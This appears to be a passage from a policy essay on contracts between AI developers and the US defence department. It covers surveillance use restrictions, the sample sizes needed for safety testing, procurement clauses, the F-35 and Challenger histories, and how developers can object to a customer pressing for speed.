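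Under Anthropic's terms, the answer depends on the meaning of "mass surveillance". The model searched the movements of 20 million people, which sounds like mass surveillance, but it singled out only 300 of them, in one investigation, which sounds more like police work. Anthropic would probably prefer to call it mass surveillance, given its worry about gaps in the law. The analyst would prefer to call it police work, and she decides. Claude might refuse because of its training, but Anthropic would not know whether it had.

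Under OpenAI's February text, she could probably go ahead. Her lawyers would argue that the data was for sale and so not private, and that a search limited to one fence and five dates is not "unconstrained". Under the March amendment, her request looks forbidden because she is deliberately tracking people in the United States, most of them presumably Americans, with commercially acquired data that can identify them. Her best reply would be that she is looking for a foreign agent and does not intend to monitor Americans, but she asked for the home location of every phone on the list. If she worked for one of the department's intelligence agencies, she should not have had access to OpenAI's service at all.

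OpenAI also has some chance of noticing. The coordinates are in Virginia, and OpenAI could train a classifier to flag requests to find where people sleep. It could then block the prompt or have its cleared staff ask about it. If the department insisted, OpenAI says it could end the contract. Ending it would also take the model away from thousands of people who had done nothing wrong, so the company would be very reluctant to do it because of 300 phones.

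Google's reported terms would probably let the analyst proceed, because the department considers the use lawful and Google has no veto. The reported limit on mass surveillance might not apply either. In its public statement, Google opposed the use of AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". The last four words may qualify only the weapons, or they may qualify the surveillance too. If the contract has the same ambiguity, the analyst can argue that she is providing the human oversight. If a filter blocked her prompt, the department could ask Google to adjust the filter.

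A better clause would describe the prohibited act and leave less to interpretation. It could read, "The customer shall not use the model to search location data on more than 1,000 people in the United States without a court order, whatever the source of the data." This would cover the analyst's request because the limit applies to the number of people whose data is searched, not the number who appear in the results. It would also still apply if the law changed.

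The department would object, correctly, that 1,000 is an arbitrary number. It would also ask what happens if an attack on the base seems imminent and no judge is available. The clause could let a named senior official approve a 72-hour exception in writing, without the developer's permission. The official would have to report the exception to the department's inspector general, and the developer would receive notice afterwards.

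The remedy should be narrow too. If the department broke the clause, the developer could withdraw support for location analysis after a written warning and leave everything else running. With a static model like Claude Gov, it could do this only in the next version. The department knows that a developer is far more likely to use this remedy than to end the whole contract.

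## Protecting time for safety testing in schedules and payment terms

Even an excellent use restriction does not ensure that a model is tested properly before delivery. Testing comes near the end of a project, so it is the easiest thing to cut when the work runs late, and a model that has had only half its tests looks the same as one that has passed them all. Whether the testing happens depends largely on contract terms such as the delivery date, the definition of an acceptable product and who pays for a delay.

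### How long a test takes

A model that gets all n of its test tasks right may have been lucky. If it fails each task with probability p, its chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually find the value of p at which this chance is 5% by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

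Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. How long that takes depends mostly on whether software or people check the answers. Software can check an answer almost instantly when the correct one is known, but a person has to look at a photograph to decide whether the model was right to call a building a command post. If ten analysts each check 100 answers a day, or about one every five minutes, the team needs 30 working days to check all 30,000.

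| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Working days | Trials needed with one failure | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 4,700 | 5 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 6 | 9,500 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 | 47,000 | 47 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 | 470,000 | 470 |

The team has to decide in advance whether its test plan allows a failure, because extending a test whenever one turns up makes the result look better than it is. A plan that allows none can reject a model that is well within the limit. If the limit is 1 error in 10,000 tasks, a model that errs once in 20,000 has only about a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error. The schedule should therefore leave room for the longer test needed to allow a failure.

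The trials also have to be independent and resemble the real work. A hundred crops of the same photograph are closer to one trial than to a hundred. Collecting the photographs and establishing the right answers beforehand can easily take longer than the test itself.

### The 30-day target

The 30-day target in Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum leaves about 21 working days between a model's public release and its deployment. If the ten analysts could spend all of them testing, they would check 21,000 answers and could at best rule out a failure rate above 1 in 7,000. Installation and security approval also take time. If those leave ten days for testing, the analysts could at best rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 3,300.

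The Department of War memorandum sets no minimum time for testing. It requires officials to report measures of "deployment velocity" for the seven flagship projects to the deputy secretary every month, but no figure for the faults that testers find. Officials have a reason to keep tests short if their boss sees only the speed figure.

The department has a good reason to want speed, though. Microsoft once took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The old model also makes mistakes while the department waits for a new one. If the model in use errs once in 1,000 tasks, and a new one completes 3,000 tasks over three days without a failure, the department has good evidence that the new one is at least as reliable. Keeping the old model for another month of tests could cause more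 errors than it prevents. Thirty days is plenty for this kind of comparison, but too short when a rare mistake could kill people and no existing model does the job.

A developer could also give the department's testers the model a month before public release, because the target period starts only at release and the memorandum doesn't prohibit earlier access. The testers would then have about 43 working days, enough for the 30,000 trials. But the developer would have to freeze the model before testing began, because results for an unfinished version may not apply to the released one.

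### Delivery dates and changes

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government is rewriting. Virtually all agencies already use the new text through temporary "deviations", according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The government has since begun to make the text permanent by proposing formal rules. The comment period for a batch that covers disputes, among other topics, closed in July 2026 (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026), and the one for commercial purchases closed in October. The government has not said when it will issue final rules.

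The Defense Department has used the new commercial rules since 1 February 2026. Its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* also lets buyers treat products from "nontraditional" defence contractors as commercial. An AI developer can therefore often ask for commercial terms, and it usually should do so for schedules.

The standard commercial clause, FAR 52.212-4, requires both sides to agree in writing to any change in the terms. The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 12 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026) contains the current version. An agency that wants the model a month early has to ask the developer, which can refuse or set a price for agreeing.

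An ordinary fixed-price contract gives the government more power. The contracting officer, who manages the contract for the agency, can order some changes without the contractor's consent. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.243-1 Changes-Fixed-Price* lists changes to the specifications of specially made goods, the method of shipment or packing, and the place of delivery, but not the delivery date. If an ordered change adds to the cost or the time needed, the officer must adjust the price, the schedule or both, according to the text on FindLaw. But the contractor can't wait for that adjustment before starting. A related clause for work paid by the hour, printed next to the Code of Federal Regulations' *52.243–4 Changes* (2004), gives the contractor 30 days to ask for an adjustment and requires it to continue the changed work even if the two sides disagree.

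Suppose an agency orders a change so that a model that sorts daytime photographs also handles infrared images. The developer should reply within those 30 days that the new task needs its own 30,000 trials, 30 more working days and the money to pay ten analysts. A developer that accepts the change and first mentions testing three months later will seem to be making excuses.

Under commercial terms, a contractor is responsible for a delay unless something beyond its control caused it, such as a flood, a strike or an act of the government. A decision to test for longer is not such a cause. Late delivery is also the only failure for which the government can end the contract without first warning the contractor and giving it a chance to fix the problem. The contractor also promises under these terms that the product is fit for the purpose described in the contract, so a developer that skips its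 tests to meet the delivery date is making a promise it has no basis for. This is a good point to raise with a customer in a hurry.

Where the test requirement appears in the contract also matters. If parts of a commercial contract conflict, the schedule of supplies and services takes precedence, while attachments rank second to last and the specification ranks last. So if the schedule sets delivery for 1 June and an attached test plan runs until 1 July, the 1 June date applies. A developer should put the tests in the schedule, as items with their own dates and prices.

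The government pays for items it has accepted, so if a completed safety evaluation is a separate item on the schedule, the government can accept it and pay for it. Government buyers may not alter the contract's payment paragraph, though they may adapt the paragraphs on changes, inspection and delay to normal commercial practice. If the contract also makes a minimum score on the safety tests a condition for accepting the model, a good demonstration alone is not enough for acceptance.

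### The duty to keep working

A developer that discovers a serious fault may want to stop work until the customer agrees to fix it. This is risky under most government contracts because they impose a duty to proceed, meaning the contractor must keep working while the two sides settle a dispute. Trope writes in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that commercial customers seldom ask for such a promise. He thinks if Google's Project Maven contract followed the usual defence rules, halting work would probably have put the company in material breach. It would also have damaged Google's official performance record, which agencies consult when they choose suppliers.

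The standard disputes clause, FAR 52.233-1, has two versions, both printed in the Department of Energy's *RFO Part 33 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025). The basic version covers disputes "arising under" the contract, which are those that another clause can resolve, such as an argument about extra time after an ordered change. The stricter version, Alternate I, also covers disputes "relating to" the contract, which no other clause can resolve.

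The difference could matter a great deal to an AI developer if an agency breaks a use restriction and the contract includes no remedy for it. Under the basic version, the developer could argue that it may stop supplying the model because its claim only relates to the contract, but under Alternate I it must keep supplying the model and argue about the breach later.

The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 33* requires the Defense Department to use the stricter version for aircraft, missiles, warships and related electronic systems, and whenever a contracting officer decides that continued work is vital to national security. An officer would very likely decide this about a model that helps to run military operations. The officer must then consider financing the continued work, so a developer in this position should ask for the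 money.

The commercial clause also contains the duty, in the narrower "arising under" form. The statute allows agencies to impose the duty but doesn't require them to, while the regulation bars buyers from changing the disputes paragraph of a commercial contract.

The duty can last a long time. For a claim over $100,000, the contracting officer has 60 days to decide or to name a date for deciding. The contractor then has 90 days to appeal to a board or 12 months to sue, and must follow the officer's decision in the meantime. If the department does replace its models every few months, a dispute about one model could continue after several of its successors have been replaced.

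The government has sound reasons for this rule. A navy can't leave a half-built ship in the dock for two years while lawyers argue about the price of steel. A contractor that wins a dispute about money can recover it later with interest, so the rule works well in those cases. But it works badly for safety disputes, because a later payment can't undo harm such as a strike on the wrong building.

The FAR does not cover other transaction agreements, so they contain no duty to proceed, changes clause or order of precedence unless the parties write them in. A developer can leave out the duty to proceed or limit it to disputes about money. It should still negotiate terms on when it may stop work, because even without that duty, a developer that has promised a model by 1 June may be in breach if it stops in May. The department can also make the usual duty a condition of the deal.

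A developer that sells through a prime contractor has to look at both the prime contract and its own subcontract. The prime contractor probably owes the government a duty to proceed and will want the same promise from its suppliers.

### What a month's delay costs

Payment terms can push a developer towards or away from testing even if nobody mentions safety. For example, two hypothetical contracts each pay $10 million for a new model due on 1 June. In May the developer finds that the model mislabels field hospitals at night. Fixing and retesting it will take a month and cost $600,000 in analysts' time.

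| | Contract tied mostly to dates | Contract with a safety milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for delivery on 1 June | $8 million, less $2 million per month late | $3 million, less $750,000 per month late |
| Remaining payment | $2 million for a successful demonstration | $7 million for passing the safety test |
| Who pays for the extra testing | Developer | Government customer |
| What a month's delay costs the developer | $2.6 million | $750,000 |
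| What the developer gets for delivering the faulty model on 1 June | $10 million | Nothing until the model passes |
| What the government pays in total after a month's delay | $8 million | $9.85 million |

Under the contract tied to dates, a developer loses $2.6 million if it reports the problem with the hospitals and nothing if it stays quiet, at least until someone notices. Many engineers would still report it, but it is unwise to buy a targeting system on terms that penalize the developer when they do.

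With the safety milestone, the government pays $1.85 million more for the same delay, and it also goes a month without the new model. A customer could reasonably prefer the first contract for a model that drafts memos, because a fault discovered in June would do little harm.

The second contract also needs careful wording. If a model counted as delivered before it had passed the test, the developer could hand over the faulty version on 1 June, collect the $3 million for punctuality, and pass in July. With $7 million depending on a pass, the developer would also have a strong reason to want an easy test. The customer should therefore choose the test cases and keep them secret. It could also pay part of the $7 million for completing the test and reporting every failure, whether or not the model passes.

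### The F-35

The F-35 fighter jet shows what can happen when production gets ahead of testing. Lockheed Martin was building the jets with new computers and software, called Technology Refresh 3, before they were ready. In July 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting new jets because of problems with the upgrade. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes the halt to delays in testing.

A year later the Pentagon started accepting jets again, with what Defense One (2025) calls a "truncated" version of the still unfinished upgrade. According to Forecast International's *A Sobering Report on the DoD’s Largest Weapons Program* (2025), government auditors found that it did so partly because potentially more than 100 aircraft, worth about $9 billion, would otherwise have stayed parked at the contractor's facility.

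GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) puts the cost of Block 4, the wider modernisation that depends on the new computers, at over $6 billion above the original estimates, and its completion at least five years late. KERA News (2025) reported that jets were delivered an average of 61 days late in 2023 and 238 days late in 2024. Officials expected the first combat-capable jets with the new computers in 2026, three years behind plan. Trouble getting parts contributed to these problems, along with testing.

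Lockheed told Defense One that it had completed all the hardware and software configurations supporting its contract for the upgrade. If so, the contract's definition of "complete" did not require a jet that could fight. AI developers and their customers can easily make the same mistake by agreeing on a delivery date without agreeing on what the model must be able to do by then.

Task & Purpose reported that Lockheed collected "hundreds of millions of dollars" in fees on aircraft it delivered late, though the fees were meant to reward faster production. The auditors judged the fees largely ineffective at getting engines and aircraft delivered on time. The Defense Department agreed to reconsider them and told GAO that it expected to finish in September 2026. A fee tied to dates may therefore not even get work delivered on time, which weakens the argument that adding a safety milestone sacrifices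 speed.

The department's decision in July 2024 was understandable, since a jet that can't fight can presumably still be used to train pilots. But each month of overlap between production and testing had made it harder to keep refusing the aircraft. Something similar can happen with an AI model. If 50,000 staff start using it before the tests are finished, they will build their procedures around it. If a serious fault then turns up, removing the model may look worse than keeping it.

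An agency can go back to last month's model in an afternoon if someone kept a copy, whereas mechanics need months to refit a fleet of jets.

### Terms that let a developer stop

The duty to proceed is a duty to perform the contract. The safest way to stop work over a fault is therefore to make stopping part of the contract. A stop condition for the target-nominating model might read:

"If reviewers confirm four or more wrong labels of protected sites in any block of 10,000 nominations, the customer shall suspend target nomination within 24 hours, and the contractor may withhold the next version until it passes the agreed test. Suspension under this paragraph counts as performance of the contract and extends all delivery dates by the length of the suspension."

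The threshold of four errors is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. A model that errs once in 10,000 nominations will make four or more errors in a block of 10,000 only about 2% of the time, so false alarms are rare. A model that is five times worse will reach four errors about 73% of the time. A threshold of two would halt the worse model about 96% of the time, but it would also halt the good one in about a quarter of all blocks, and the customer would soon stop taking the halts seriously. These figures assume that reviewers notice every error and that the errors are independent.

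It makes sense for the customer, rather than the developer, to suspend the model. A developer can't switch off a model that runs on the department's own systems, and the president's June 2026 directive is hostile to suppliers that can switch off their models. The clause should also suspend only the function that failed, so that a fault in target nomination doesn't stop other staff from using the model to summarise reports.

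The department may worry that a developer with moral objections will keep finding faults. To address this, the contract can let a named official end the suspension by signing a statement that accepts the risk. The developer then has to continue, but the official has accepted the risk knowing about the hospitals. A developer that could not accept being overruled in this way objects on principle, and should negotiate a use restriction instead.

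A test gate works similarly before the model goes into use. The model does not move from testing to operations until it passes, unless the same official signs a risk acceptance. Both sides should have the right to enforce the gate, because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive the department's own testing rules, and a customer can usually waive a contractual protection that exists only for its own benefit. If the developer has its own right to withhold the model until testing is complete, the department needs the developer's agreement or a signed risk acceptance to use the model sooner. Rosen argues that contracts are no substitute for proper rules on military AI. She is right that a gate in one company's contract does not affect its competitors' models, but it may be the only gate available this year.

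Rollback rights help when testing misses a fault. The developer could agree to keep the previous version available under the same licence for 90 days after each update, and the department could agree to return to it when a stop condition is met. GSA's new clause for civilian agencies already requires suppliers to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model, but notice is of little use if the old model is no longer available when a problem appears. Keeping two versions available costs money, and the older one may have security holes that the newer one fixes, so 90 days is probably better than a year.

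Finally, the contract should pay for a fixed number of evaluation days. For the 30,000 trials, the schedule could list 30 working days at an agreed daily rate, with an option for 17 more if the plan allows one failure. The evaluation period should start when the customer has supplied the test cases and cleared the analysts, and the delivery date should be extended by a day for each day the customer is late. The government will want a limit in return, because a developer with an open-ended right to test could block delivery indefinitely. After 47 days, the official can accept the remaining risk or decline the model, and a developer that wants more time has to persuade the official with the test results so far.

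## Objecting when the customer presses for speed

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at the rocket maker Morton Thiokol tried to talk their customer, NASA, out of a launch. They had worrying test results but no proof, and they failed. The next morning the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by the former attorney general William Rogers, later questioned the main participants in public, so the argument is unusually well documented.

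### What the engineers knew

Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments. A rubber O-ring at each joint kept the burning gas inside, and a second O-ring behind it served as a backup. A 1977 test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, although the designers had expected it to close. Thiokol saw no serious problem at that stage, but its customer was more cautious. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wanted design changes. By the end of 1982 Marshall had accepted that the backup might not work once the joint opened, so a single failed O-ring could destroy the shuttle.

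In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest launch until then. Hot gas got past the main O-ring in two of the joints between booster segments, and Thiokol's seal expert, Roger Boisjoly, found soot-blackened grease behind it. A booster joint has to seal in a fraction of a second. Thiokol then squeezed O-rings between metal plates and moved the plates apart to imitate a joint opening. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

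That July Boisjoly warned Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, that the company could lose a flight unless it set up a team to fix the joint. Thiokol set up the team, but it struggled to get help from other departments. Bob Ebeling, a manager who worked with the team, opened his October report with "HELP!" He came to believe Thiokol should stop shipping boosters until it had a fix. When a member of the Presidential Commission asked whether he had told anyone, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

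In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a more reassuring account, saying that the joint was a critical problem but that it was safe to keep flying. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring entries in its problem-tracking system, though nobody had fixed the joint. The Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request explained, "Because I was asked to do it."

### The teleconference

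The forecast for the launch was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers in Utah faxed their charts to Marshall in Alabama and to the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, and at 8.45 p.m. Eastern time the three groups began a conference call. Lund presented the recommendation not to launch with O-rings colder than 53°F.

George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said that he was "appalled" but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. He acknowledged he may have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, but he thought only the people with him in Florida had heard him.

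Mulloy had a reasonable case. Soot had also got past O-rings on a flight at 75°F. Boosters had fired successfully on the ground at temperatures as low as 40°F, though before those tests technicians had smoothed the putty that shields the O-rings, which they could not do before a real flight. The 53°F limit was only the temperature of the coldest launch so far. When someone asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he said he couldn't.

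The engineers could have worked out better numbers that night. The managers had compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear pattern with temperature. After the accident, the Commission added the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had heat damage or soot in the joints between segments, compared with three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is (7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21), or about 0.3%. All four cold flights also came after NASA raised the pressure of its leak test in early 1984, which let more hot gas reach the O-rings. But six of the 15 flights since that change had damage, and the same calculation for those flights still gives only about 1%.

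Thiokol's booster programme manager, Joe Kilminster, at first backed his engineers. Then he asked for five minutes off the call, and the break lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when nobody seemed to be listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch.

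Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy wanted it in writing, so Kilminster signed and faxed it. In Florida, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing. He could see why NASA questioned the 53°F limit, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood was the lowest temperature the booster was qualified for. NASA officials told him it was not his concern.

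Around midnight Mulloy and his boss, Stanley Reinartz, phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. They discussed the ships that would recover the boosters but not the O-rings. Mulloy considered the O-ring matter resolved at his level. The launch director wasn't told about it either, and he told the Commission that he would not have launched if he had known.

### Who had to prove what

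Before a launch, Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. Lund later testified about that evening, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He did not notice the reversal until days later.

Nobody could have met that standard. Boisjoly could not have proved that the cold would make all six joints fail because, as the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out, five of them did not.

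AI developers have the same difficulty. If a model mislabels a protected site once in 2,000 nominations, the developer can't prove that tomorrow's list of 100 contains a mistake, and there is about a 95% chance that it doesn't. The developer can only show that the model hasn't passed the agreed test, so the customer has to accept, well before any deadline, that the model can't be used until it passes.

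Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum discourages refusals by requiring whoever refuses a request to sign an explanation. An official who approves a request over an objection should have to sign one too.

### Pressure or habit

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice "in order to accommodate a major customer". They had financial reasons to do so. NASA brought the company $300 million to $400 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast*. Thiokol was negotiating a contract to supply boosters for another 60 flights, and in December NASA had announced that it would open part of the next contract to competitors.

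The existing contract did little to reward caution. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported a House committee's finding that Thiokol was eligible for an incentive fee of about $75 million, close to the maximum, despite more than 25 leaks past the seals. Losing a mission could cost it $10 million in fees, or roughly ten days of its revenue from NASA. After the accident, Thiokol gave up $10 million on the condition that NASA did not formally hold it responsible. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1988) reports that the estimated cost of the contract grew from $594 million to $1,367 million, partly to pay for the redesign.

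These figures establish a motive, but they can't show what the four managers were thinking. Mason said NASA's comments made little difference to him.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first believed the Commission's account of the Challenger launch, but rejected it after years in the archives. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes the launch as a mistake, not misconduct. When engineers found damage after a flight, they analysed it and classified it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight came back safely, that level of damage became the standard for judging later flights. She calls this the "normalization of deviance". The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves produced the analyses that justified earlier launches.

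Vaughan also found that the Commission had misread some of the evidence. Mulloy had waived a formal restriction on launches six times in a row, which looked reckless to outsiders, but at NASA a waiver was a documented exception that followed an extra review. And of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. Boisjoly rejected Vaughan's account, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets," but most of the people she interviewed accepted it.

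Vaughan explains the years before the launch convincingly, but the half-hour break less well. During the break, Thiokol's managers reversed their advice without any new test results, although Mason said they gave more weight to an old test in which badly cut O-rings had still sealed. Two engineers with the same training and employer as the managers kept objecting. Pressure from the customer seems the likelier explanation for the reversal.

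If the Commission is right, a developer should make sure that the pay of the people who judge safety doesn't depend on the customer's goodwill. This is not enough if Vaughan is right that even honest engineers with secure jobs can get used to a fault. Suppose each new version of a model makes 30% more errors than the last, and the customer approves each because the previous one caused no trouble. After six monthly versions, the error rate is 1.3^6, or nearly five times the original. The developer should therefore compare every version with the original limit, not with the previous version.

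NASA's habit persisted after Challenger. In 2003, a piece of foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return. The investigators' findings were similar to those on Challenger, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

### An objection that the customer has to answer

Thiokol had more power that night than its managers seem to have realised. Hardy had said he would not launch against their advice. If they had repeated that advice, NASA would have had to postpone the launch or find someone willing to overrule the contractor. A developer may well lose an argument like this, and a duty to proceed may require it to keep working. But it should maintain its objection and let the customer overrule it, rather than change it to an approval.

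The two sides should agree on a procedure before they have anything to argue about. For the target-nominating model, an objection addressed to a named official might read:

"Version 7 labelled 9 of 20,000 protected sites in night images as military targets. The agreed limit is 1 in 10,000. We recommend against using version 7 to nominate targets at night. We will withdraw this recommendation when a corrected version completes 30,000 night images without a failure. Please accept our recommendation, or accept the risk in writing, by noon on Thursday."

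The recommendation has to be blunt, because officials miss polite warnings. On the morning of the Challenger launch, Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, worried that ice on the launch pad might damage it. One of its vice-presidents testified that he told NASA his company could not assure that it was safe to fly. NASA's director of shuttle engineering did not take this as a "no", and the Commission agreed that the advice was ambiguous. Thiokol's first call, the afternoon before the launch, also left one Marshall manager thinking that the company wanted a delay and another thinking that it had only raised questions. A developer can check by asking the official to restate the objection. If the reply mentions "concerns" but no recommendation, the official has not understood it.

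With a stated condition for withdrawing the objection, the customer knows what it has to do and the developer can't invent new complaints. Thiokol's condition was flawed because if nobody may launch in colder weather than before, no flight can ever show whether colder weather is safe. A test of a complete joint at 30°F would have been a better condition. Developers can also abandon a condition under pressure or make it stricter after the model has met it. Both changes are easy to notice if the customer and the developer each keep a dated copy. Any change without new test results needs an explanation.

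The official who would sign the risk acceptance should have to answer the objection. In January 1978 a branch chief at Marshall sent his superior a memo saying that the joint needed changes to prevent a catastrophic failure. He got no response, wrote again a year later, and apparently got no response to that either. An unanswered objection should therefore go to the next official up as soon as the deadline passes, and a reply like "Noted, thank you" should not count as an answer. The customer will reasonably want to limit how much of its officials' time this takes, and if a developer files thirty objections a month, officials will soon stop reading them.

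The record should show who disagreed. Kilminster's fax carried only his signature, and by 5 a.m. Marshall's director had heard that Thiokol and Marshall agreed. Every engineer, including those who favour going ahead, should write down a view before the managers give theirs, because a file with only the dissenters' opinions would mislead a later investigator. Sudden unanimity after a two-hour argument is a warning sign, and so is a fault log entry closed without a fix.

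Finally, engineers need a way to raise objections without going through the manager who holds the account. McDonald had asked for an engineering decision, but the recommendation still went out through the manager who dealt with NASA every day. An AI developer should let its engineers go to a safety lead whose bonus doesn't depend on the contract, and from there to an official outside the customer's programme, ideally in a body with the power to stop work. Such routes often go unused. NASA had asked everyone to contact Aldrich or his superior with objections about the weather, yet nobody from Thiokol did. If no engineer uses the route during a year of monthly releases, the developer should find out whether they had no objections or were afraid to raise them.

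### When a warning protects the developer

A written warning can also help a developer in court. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court considered the death of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned because his escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The court held that people can't use state law to sue a military supplier over a design defect if:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
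- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not

Without the duty to warn, the court reasoned, suppliers would have an incentive to keep quiet, since a warning might cost them the contract.

It is unclear how far this government contractor defence would protect an AI developer. Nobody writes precise specifications for the billions of numbers inside a model, and the government often buys a product that the developer designed for the public. The court said that when an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no particular interest in how their hatches open. A maximum error rate in a contract might count as a specification, and a model that stays below it might conform even when it mislabels a hospital. No court seems to have ruled on this. The duty to warn covers only dangers the developer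 knows about, so testing less reduces what it has to disclose.

The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed contractors' protection further in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), decided on 22 April. A soldier sued a contractor for its own negligence over a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for the contractor, which the military had required to hire Afghans. The court let the suit go ahead. According to the passage that Faegre Drinker quotes, a contractor ordinarily has a constitutional defence only when someone sues it "precisely for accomplishing what the Federal Government requested". Morrison Foerster (2026) explain that courts must now ask whether the government required or authorised the particular conduct.

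This could matter a great deal for safeguards. Suppose a developer warns that removing a filter will cause the model to make more mistakes, and the department then orders the removal in writing. The developer can argue that it did what the government requested. That argument is much weaker if the developer removes the filter on its own to please the customer. An any-lawful-use clause probably doesn't help, because it permits uses such as targeting without requesting a particular design. A developer that expects to lose a dispute over a safeguard therefore has a legal as well as a moral reason to make the customer overrule it in writing.

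### Protection for employees who report a danger

If the developer won't object, its employees may have to. A U.S. law, *Contractor employees* (10 U.S.C. 4701), forbids defence contractors and subcontractors from dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing an employee for reporting problems such as lawbreaking related to a contract, gross mismanagement or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The employee needs only a reasonable belief, not proof, which is a much fairer standard than the one Lund thought he had to meet.

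The employee also has to tell the right people. These include members of Congress, inspectors general, GAO, the department's contract managers, and company officials whose job is to investigate misconduct, but not journalists. An employee who suffers a reprisal can complain to the department's inspector general, and can sue if the department has not ordered a remedy within 210 days.

The protection fits some AI disputes badly. An engineer who objects to lawful mass surveillance, for example, has a weak claim, because the surveillance may involve no lawbreaking and no danger to health or safety. The claim is good if the engineer reports that a model mislabels hospitals, although the company might argue that patients in a foreign war zone are not the "public" Congress had in mind. The statute also may not cover work under an other transaction agreement, so a developer that signs one should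 promise its staff the same protection in writing.

Objecting is even harder in classified work, because the statute gives nobody a right to disclose classified information. It also excludes reports about an intelligence agency's activities by employees of that agency's contractors, which leaves out some of the work that worries people most, such as surveillance by the National Security Agency. A separate law protects those employees if they report through authorised channels, such as the inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. An engineer who picks the wrong channel could lose a security clearance or face prosecution. Before anyone starts classified work, the developer should tell them which inspector general and which committee can lawfully hear a complaint, and which lawyer has the clearance to advise them.

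## Negotiating when the customer threatens penalties

In February 2026 the Defense Department told Anthropic that if it did not accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, the department would stop the company from working with the armed forces, anyone affiliated with them, and every other federal agency. NASA never spelled out what Thiokol would lose by standing firm. Emails and sworn statements that came out in court show the Anthropic talks in detail, although the two sides still disagree about some of the most important conversations.

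### From one platform to every deployment

The talks began in autumn 2025 and at first covered only the GenAI.mil platform. By the end of the year, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), they covered every current and future deployment of Claude at the department. Anthropic could therefore no longer turn down the new platform and keep its existing work. It still kept its two restrictions, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

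From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged arguments and draft contract language by email. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes some of the messages. In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped to hear Anthropic's "revised POV". Amodei repeated his two limits. Michael called them "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles".

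Amodei had apparently tried to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones. Michael replied that there was "no distinction in our world" between them. He had a point, since a ship's gun that shoots down missiles can also sink a fishing boat. But the department's own directive on autonomous weapons makes a similar distinction when it exempts from senior review some systems that defend bases and vehicles. Anthropic might have done better to propose the directive's categories, because Michael would have found it harder to call those unworkable.

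Amodei objected that American law permits some of the surveillance he wanted to rule out. The department told OpenAI that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Both may have been sincere. A government lawyer may not think buying phone location data counts as surveillance, while Amodei clearly did. When a customer says the law already forbids something, the developer should name a specific act and ask whether the law forbids it.

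### Two disputed conversations

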